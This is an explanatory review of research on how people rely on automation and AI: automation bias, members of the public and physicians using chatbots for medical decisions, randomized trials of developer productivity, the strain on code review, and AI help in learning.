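The weaker AI is the better choice for a firm only if recruiters correct enough of its mistakes to exceed the accuracy of the better AI working alone. A recruiter who followed every recommendation would only match the AI's own accuracy. Recruiters correct enough mistakes in the example above, but if careful reading caught 30% of mistakes instead of 60%, those using the weaker AI would end on 82.5, below the better AI. An employer would need to know how well its own recruiters correct mistakes, and whether they would still do so after a year of reading résumés.

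### Routine gains and losses when automation fails

Skitka's students did better with the aid on ordinary events but worse when it failed. Researchers have asked whether both effects grow as machines take over more of the work. They often describe the amount of automation with a ten-step scale. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of people supervising four simulated drones by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), uses a version of this scale. The machine gives no help at level 1, suggests one action at level 4, acts if the person approves at level 5, and decides everything and ignores the person at level 10.

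Automating part of a task can raise a person's awareness of the situation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a control task with different parts automated. In normal conditions, performance improved most when the machine carried out the chosen action, but people recovered less well if that kind of automation failed. When the machine chose among the options, people reported lower workload and had higher situation awareness, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris's experiment would suggest. Perhaps the machine's choices freed people to watch the situation. If so, the effect of reliance on awareness depends on which part of the job a person hands over and what she does with the time.

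The broadest evidence for a trade-off comes from Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. While the machine worked, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and had lower situation awareness. The losses were most serious when the automation recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information.

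By this account, a navigation assistant that shows traffic on a map is safer when it fails than one that tells the driver where to turn. A driver using the map still has to choose a route, so she knows why she is on it.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among professional operators working through realistic scenarios in nuclear control-room simulators. They question whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work. The operators had years of training and could rely on colleagues, procedures and alarms, while a student with ten minutes' practice in a laboratory task has only the gauges.

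Professional operators are hard to recruit, and a null result can also come from a small sample. Professional experience does not prevent every failure, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed. The nuclear studies are best read as a reason to test for the trade-off in a given workplace before assuming it exists there. The test should include rare failures, because automation that harms awareness may still improve every routine measure for months.

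Middle levels of automation are a common compromise. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier drone research in which performance was best when the agent asked for consent before acting, and worse with either no automation or full autonomy. They also cite evidence that people under a heavy workload may use automation even when they don't trust it much. The busiest operators may therefore approve the agent's requests without checking them, just to keep up.

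### When looking less makes sense

Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a person who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be using her attention well. Even the best monitoring strategy will miss some failures when a person has other things to watch, so a missed failure is not by itself evidence of complacency. To establish complacency, researchers would have to show that she checked less often than she should have.

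In Skitka's experiment, the unaided students had to find an event for themselves about every 40 seconds. The aided students had to find one only when the aid was silent, about every 11 minutes, so it was sensible for them to look at the gauges less. A person who looked every 17 seconds would catch 10 / 17 = 59% of events that lasted ten seconds, the same share the aided group caught. The group's 41% miss rate is therefore compatible with checking the gauges three or four times a minute while steering. This is only a rough guide, because two of the six silent events were points on the map instead of gauge readings, and people may look without noticing.

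The defence would be stronger if the students had used the attention they saved. They did not follow the moving target significantly better than the unaided group, and they found the task just as difficult. They may have gained something the experiment did not measure, or checked less without benefiting from it.

The pilots' response to the false fire alarm is also hard to explain as rational monitoring. They had a specific reason to check the indicators in front of them, and the decision was serious. Their later answers show that they would have wanted more evidence. They were over-relying on the machine, but a student who missed a gauge reading while checking at sensible intervals was not necessarily doing so.

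Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object even to the term "over-reliance". They argue that it misleads organisations about what goes wrong, and so leads them to favour training or new procedures when the cause may lie elsewhere. A person who misses an event when an alerting system gives no alert may have trusted the system too much, or she may have searched properly and failed to recognise something hard to see. If the machine misses the same difficult cases that people do, both will often fail on the same case even when the person doesn't rely on the machine at all. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare how people perform on the same cases with and without the machine, as Skitka did.

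### Tests with newer AI

Most of these experiments used aids that announced a red gauge or marked a faulty board. Their error rates are weak evidence about present-day AI, which gives reasons for its answers and lets users ask about them. But the basic method still works, and researchers have used it with language models.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose. All had completed training in using AI, which covered the need to evaluate its advice, and they could consult or ignore a language model's recommendations. Half the doctors had sound recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

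As with the Puzzle Master's clues, no group worked without help, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of right advice. The AI's advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than a doctor would expect from a good system. Such frequent mistakes gave doctors more chances to become suspicious than they would have in a hospital where the AI erred once a week, so the study may underestimate how readily they would accept a rare mistake.

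An observational study of colonoscopy suggests that habits formed while working with a machine can persist after it is switched off. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined procedures at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had become used to being prompted. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. Recording where doctors looked, as Cymek and colleagues did with the circuit boards, would help to show whether they had stopped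 searching parts of the image or had stopped recognising what was there.

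## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis has relied on it too much. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can also reach a wrong answer, even when the chatbot could have given them the right one or already had. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap between what chatbots could answer and what their users concluded, in a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

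### Ten scenarios and four sources of help

Each participant read one or two of ten descriptions of a person with a health problem at home. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives the examples of a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who feels constantly out of breath and exhausted. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The descriptions also included irrelevant details that participants had to ignore.

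Participants then chose which of five levels of care the person needed: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, an urgent one, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They were also asked to name every medical condition relevant to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had independently listed the conditions worth considering. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

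Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups and collected 600 answers from each. Three groups had to consult a chatbot at least once per scenario, and each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which could search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models to see how they performed without a person.

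| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | at most about 48% | not significantly different |

People given a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing care and significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is the basis for the 48% in the table. The control group was also more likely to name "red flag" conditions, which are serious conditions a doctor would want to rule out. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

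The models alone outperformed the people using them by a much wider margin at identifying conditions than at choosing the level of care. The models averaged only 56.3% on the level of care, so a person who always followed their advice would still often have chosen wrongly. With Llama 3, people did not do significantly worse than the model alone.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and participants in identifying conditions. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed five would have had an advantage even if its judgment was no better. This does not affect the comparison with the control group in the same way, because people wrote the answers in both groups.

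### What the conversations contained

The help could fail if participants left out a symptom, the chatbot responded badly to a good description, or participants did not use a correct suggestion. To see which happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

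Two people with the haemorrhage scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleed, though Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. The first person may not have known that the detail mattered, but a doctor would have asked about it. The symptoms the first person did describe were already worrying enough to make "lie down" poor advice.

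Some errors came from the models alone. In two conversations, the chatbot focused on a single term that was not central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. A chatbot gave one British participant part of a US telephone number and the Australian emergency number. Participants also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a reply mainly about stress.

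Even so, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of 68.6%. The average for the models alone was 94.9%, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers contained a relevant condition. The losses were therefore:

Before or during the conversation: 94.9 − 68.6 = 26.3 points

Between the conversation and the final answer: 68.6 − 34.5 = at least 34.1 points

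Most of the loss occurred at the last step, after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen. The loss there was probably larger than measured, since some participants would have thought of the right condition without the chatbot. The loss at the earlier step may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, whereas a participant might have asked only whether to see a doctor.

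Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than the roughly 34% they would have averaged by picking from the suggestions at random.

The transcripts and participants' comments give some idea of how people chose. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later, which was a sensible check but left out something the chatbot needed. But one participant, whose scenario involved pain from a kidney stone, steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it had misinterpreted the symptoms.

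Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The rate at which each model mentioned a relevant condition has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the models' ranking on this measure is uncertain.

Participants who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming medical conditions, yet they were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. They may have had no way to tell that their answers were worse.

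All of these participants were imagining their symptoms. A real patient knows where it hurts without reading a description, and has more reason to be careful than someone earning £2.25 for the task. But real patients may be frightened or in pain, and they have no doctor-written account to copy from. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate how much help is lost in real use.

### Why exam scores and simulated patients did not predict the result

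Developers often test medical chatbots with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

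An exam question gives the important facts in medical language and a set of answers to choose from, while a patient with a sore stomach doesn't know which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by taking a history, asking about the problem and its background. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis based on the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions leave out both history-taking and the last stage, where a person decides what to do with the answer.

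Simulated patients should come closer to real use because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, telling it to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. The simulated patients and the real participants named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios.

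The simulated patients were also far more uniform than the human participants. Each combination of model and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. One model simulated every patient, so it could not reproduce the differences between 1,298 people. It also still had its medical knowledge, whatever its instructions, which probably helped it mention the right symptoms and identify good suggestions.

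### Physicians with GPT-4

Lack of medical knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier experiment found a similar gap among doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Without knowing which group each physician was in, graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

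The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

These physicians had the whole case in writing and knew the medical terms, so unlike patients, they did not have to decide which symptoms to mention. But their prompts may have been less effective than the one Goh and colleagues refined over several attempts to test GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. The physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

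The 92% is also less certain than the gap suggests, because it comes from 18 answers (three runs through six cases). The confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points.

Physicians did benefit from GPT-4 on a different kind of task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. This may be because a physician can improve a treatment plan by adding a suggestion to it, but has to give up their own diagnosis to accept a different one.

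### Trained physicians, students and a 2026 model

Researchers have since tried to help physicians make better use of the models. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a custom version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for reasoning through a diagnosis with a physician. If poor prompting is part of the problem, this could help by reducing the need for each physician to learn how to write good prompts.

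A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit than Goh and colleagues had. According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), 58 physicians first completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those who then used GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional online resources.

The Pakistani trial shows that GPT-4o helped trained physicians, but it can't show whether the training was the reason, because physicians in both groups had received it. Training may explain why the difference was larger than the two points in the American trial, but other factors may too. The Pakistani physicians had more room to improve, since their control group scored 43% and the American one 74%, and they used a newer model. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a random half of the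 physicians and give all of them the chatbot.

Medical students also took up much of the help they were offered in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Of the top diagnoses given by 34 students with a language model, 77.5% were correct, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an uncommon inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. A chatbot may help most when users, like these students, can describe a case but not solve it. However, these results don't show that the students judged the model's answers well, because students who copied every answer would also have been right whenever the model was.

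The most recent evidence is an experiment from April 2026, reported in the revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The 101 participating US physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician completed two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher for actions that specialists had judged appropriate and lower for inappropriate ones, with the most weight on actions that could prevent or cause severe harm.

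Physicians scored modestly higher with access to AI than with conventional resources, but still below the leading models working alone. Some did not use the AI. In cases where physicians used the GPT-5.4 assistant, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did not score higher. The chat records show that GPT-5.4 often recommended appropriate actions that physicians then left out of their plans.

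Wu and colleagues calculated how physicians' plans would have scored if the physicians had added every one of GPT-5.4's recommendations, good and bad. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, so each contained useful recommendations that the other lacked. On this measure, the physicians would have done better to accept every recommendation than to choose among them as they did.

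Some of that loss may come from the automated grader, which often counted an action as missing if a plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not have seen as part of the question. A plan that contains everything from both sources might score well but be too long to be useful in a clinic.

GPT-5.4 was the strongest model the researchers had found for the task in April 2026, but OpenAI and its competitors have released newer ones since. The experiment also tested only physicians. Bean and colleagues studied the public, using models available in 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better. A model that asks more questions might recover some of the information patients leave out, but it would not necessarily help them choose among its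 suggestions, the step where most was lost.

### Failed uptake and over-reliance

The gap in Bean and colleagues' experiment mostly reflects under-reliance, because participants failed to use correct help. If they had copied every condition the chatbot mentioned, about 69% would have named a relevant one, roughly twice the actual share. This figure overstates the value of copying, since the scoring ignored wrong conditions, but it shows that accepting too much help did not cause the low scores.

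In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by contrast, the recommendations included planted errors, so doctors who copied more of the recommendations would have made more of those errors.

A person can fail to use good help and follow bad help in the same conversation, for example by choosing the wrong suggestion when the chatbot has given one right and one wrong. About 61% of the conditions that Bean and colleagues' participants listed were irrelevant, and some of these presumably came from the chatbot.

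The experiment cannot show how often this happened, because participants gave no answer before the conversation. A trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, listed in Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, compares people's first guesses with their decisions after using a chatbot or a search engine. This lets researchers count separately how often people accept useful corrections and how often they resist harmful ones.

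People may also fail to use a chatbot's advice because they distrust chatbots in general. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, people in experiments were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. But those experiments mostly measured what people intended to do, and Bean and colleagues' results could be explained at least as well by people being willing to use a chatbot's suggestions but not knowing which ones are right.

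The distinction matters because a remedy for one fault can worsen the other. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might protect a patient from a wrong diagnosis, but it could also lead her to ignore advice to go to hospital. A chatbot that states its most likely conclusion clearly should be easier to follow, including when that conclusion is wrong. Even good advice can be incomplete. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations, so a physician who followed every recommendation would still have to notice what was missing.

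## Programmers and students: output during help and skill after it

Programmers and students use AI over longer stretches of work than a patient who mainly needs one good answer about a headache, so researchers can measure how fast they finish a task, how much useful work they complete, and what they can do once the AI is gone. AI help can improve one of these outcomes while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. A programmer may finish a task faster with AI, complete no more useful work overall, and be unable to do a similar task without it.

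### Believed and measured speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin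 flip, they could not appear faster by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table shows what this result and people's expectations would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
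| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured times came from the developers' own reports, yet the developers got the overall effect backwards. Each of them did a task only once, so they couldn't compare its time with how long it would have taken the other way. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

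The developers may also have underestimated how long they took with AI because the work felt easier, as some of them reported. In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the AI's output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

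The developers were free to ignore the AI, so the slowdown implies that they often used it when they would have finished sooner alone. If their aim was speed, that is over-reliance. A developer might reasonably accept slower work because it is easier, but these developers believed they were saving 20% of their time, so they could not have properly weighed ease against speed.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: too much optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. The researchers point out that these results don't rule out large time savings on small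 new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### A follow-up that some developers refused to join

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, recruiting 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include no effect.

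METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change because of selection effects. Some developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

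To illustrate what withholding tasks can do, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each.

All ten tasks: 600 minutes without AI, 420 with it, a saving of 30%

Now suppose she keeps back three of the four tasks on which AI helps.

Remaining seven tasks: 420 minutes without AI, 375 with it, a saving of 11%

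Tasks are still assigned at random, but the trial now measures AI's effect only on work that developers were willing to do without it. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20% speedup after trying to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose values that favoured AI, so the figure shows how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

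The first trial had some of this problem too. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, so the true slowdown in 2025 may have been smaller than 19%, at least across all of that person's work.

Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long a task took, because they did other work while they waited. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

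The refusals are hard to interpret. Developers may have refused because AI saved them so much time, but they may also have become worse at working without it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers had become slower without AI, the trial would have shown a larger benefit from AI even if they were no faster with it than before. Testing the same developers without AI at intervals would show whether they had slowed down.

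METR has also surveyed people about AI use, which is cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" because respondents find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The errors can be large. In the first trial, the developers' belief differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points.

### More code than people can review

Faster coding helps a team only if the rest of the team can deal with the code. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024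 to April 2026.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

AI's share of the increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and put the gain at about 1.5 times by April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so enthusiasm or workload could account for part of the gain. Two methods that compared AI users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows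 with use.

The extra work fell on reviewers. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These shares don't show how much reviewing people did. The table converts them into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the opening shares apply to early 2025.

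| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so reviews with comments barely rose per reviewer, from 39 to 43 (65 / 1.5) on this scale. He and colleagues also found this directly, as the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

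Three thoughtful reviews a month may be close to the most a busy programmer can manage. If so, review limits how much AI-written code a team can take on, much as a patient's understanding limits how much of a chatbot's advice she can use. Giving every programmer a faster AI would then mostly add code that nobody has read.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may have reasonably left a routine check to the AI. The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

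But people undo only the faults they notice, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer. Adding changes with known faults to the queue would test this better. The same method, planting faulty boards, could keep factory inspectors attentive when they work beside a reliable machine.

Reviewers also scrutinized AI-written code at least as much as other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the company's AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without it. The labeled requests received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The decline in review therefore seems due more to a shortage of reviewers' time than to blind faith in AI's code.

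*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced it.

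*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. This is worrying because maintainers would normally want to look harder at changes from people who know the code less well.

Quality also looks less reassuring in data from many companies than in data from the one company He and colleagues studied. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites a panel of 22,000 developers tracked by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster.

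The company that He and colleagues studied was an unusually favourable place for AI because it had no limits on spending and many new projects. When developers used AI, their output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference may help explain why output rose at the company while developers slowed down in METR's first trial, where the projects were ten years old on average. The tools had also improved by 2026.

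### From code to released software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through later stages of the work, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include fewer undetected AI users.

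The estimates shrink with each stage for developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, one that works alongside the developer and one that works alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

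Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which people still have to do some work that AI output cannot easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value this far below 1 means that extra code is of little use without extra human work.

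A simplified version of the model, with a single stage and equal weight on each input, shows how tight this limit is. Let C be the amount of code and R the amount of human work on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3:

Output = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × R⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than that. Doubling both code and human work doubles output. On these assumptions, a team that already has twice the code would gain far more from another reviewer than from a faster AI.

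The number of releases may understate the benefit, because one release can contain many new features. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose across them, though only a little on one. Total use of apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor, or people need longer to find and adopt good ones. The data cannot separate these explanations, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use.

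### Practice marks and exam marks

A programmer at work wants finished software, but a student's finished exercises are worth little unless she learns from them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested what high-school students could do after using AI to practise mathematics. According to PsyPost, the randomized trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty ordinary classes. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the course.

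Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like the standard ChatGPT. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model with instructions designed to protect learning. A third group had no AI, and all three groups later worked without it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results as percentages relative to the group without AI. Setting that group's score to 100 on each test shows the reversal clearly.

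| Help during practice | Practice score | Later exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutoring version | 227 | near 100 |

Both chatbots greatly raised students' practice marks, but those marks were a poor guide to exam results. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam than those who had practised without AI. The instructions in the tutoring version largely prevented this harm. Students who used that version more than doubled their practice scores, but on the exam they did not clearly beat classmates who had practised without AI.

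*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". A player in Delia's rescue game could remember a rule after hearing it once, but a student who copies answers gets help with every problem and may remember nothing. Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on the aim, because copying is a good way to get a high practice mark but prepares a student badly for an exam.

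Students did not seem to notice the difference. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, including high achievers. The METR developers were similarly too optimistic about their speed. Neither group could see how they would have done without help.

AI help with mathematics can also leave people better at it. In an experiment with 274 participants (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*), people who received hints from ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

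The two experiments offered different kinds of help. The hints came ready-made, while students with the plain chatbot could ask for whatever they wanted, including the answer. The comparison groups also differed, because the Turkish students without AI were still in ordinary mathematics classes. People who are stuck with no help may learn something from almost any decent explanation. With 274 people spread over three kinds of help and four topics, each combination had only about 23 people, too few for firm conclusions about any one topic.

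### Programmers learning a new library

Skilled workers also need to learn new parts of their skill on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, says the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, and none knew Trio.

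After a warm-up, participants built two features with Trio, then took a quiz that the researchers had told them to expect. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reports that half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant and the others had only web search and documentation.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Was the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time on the task | about 19.5 minutes | about 23 minutes | No |
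| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% | Yes (p = 0.01) |

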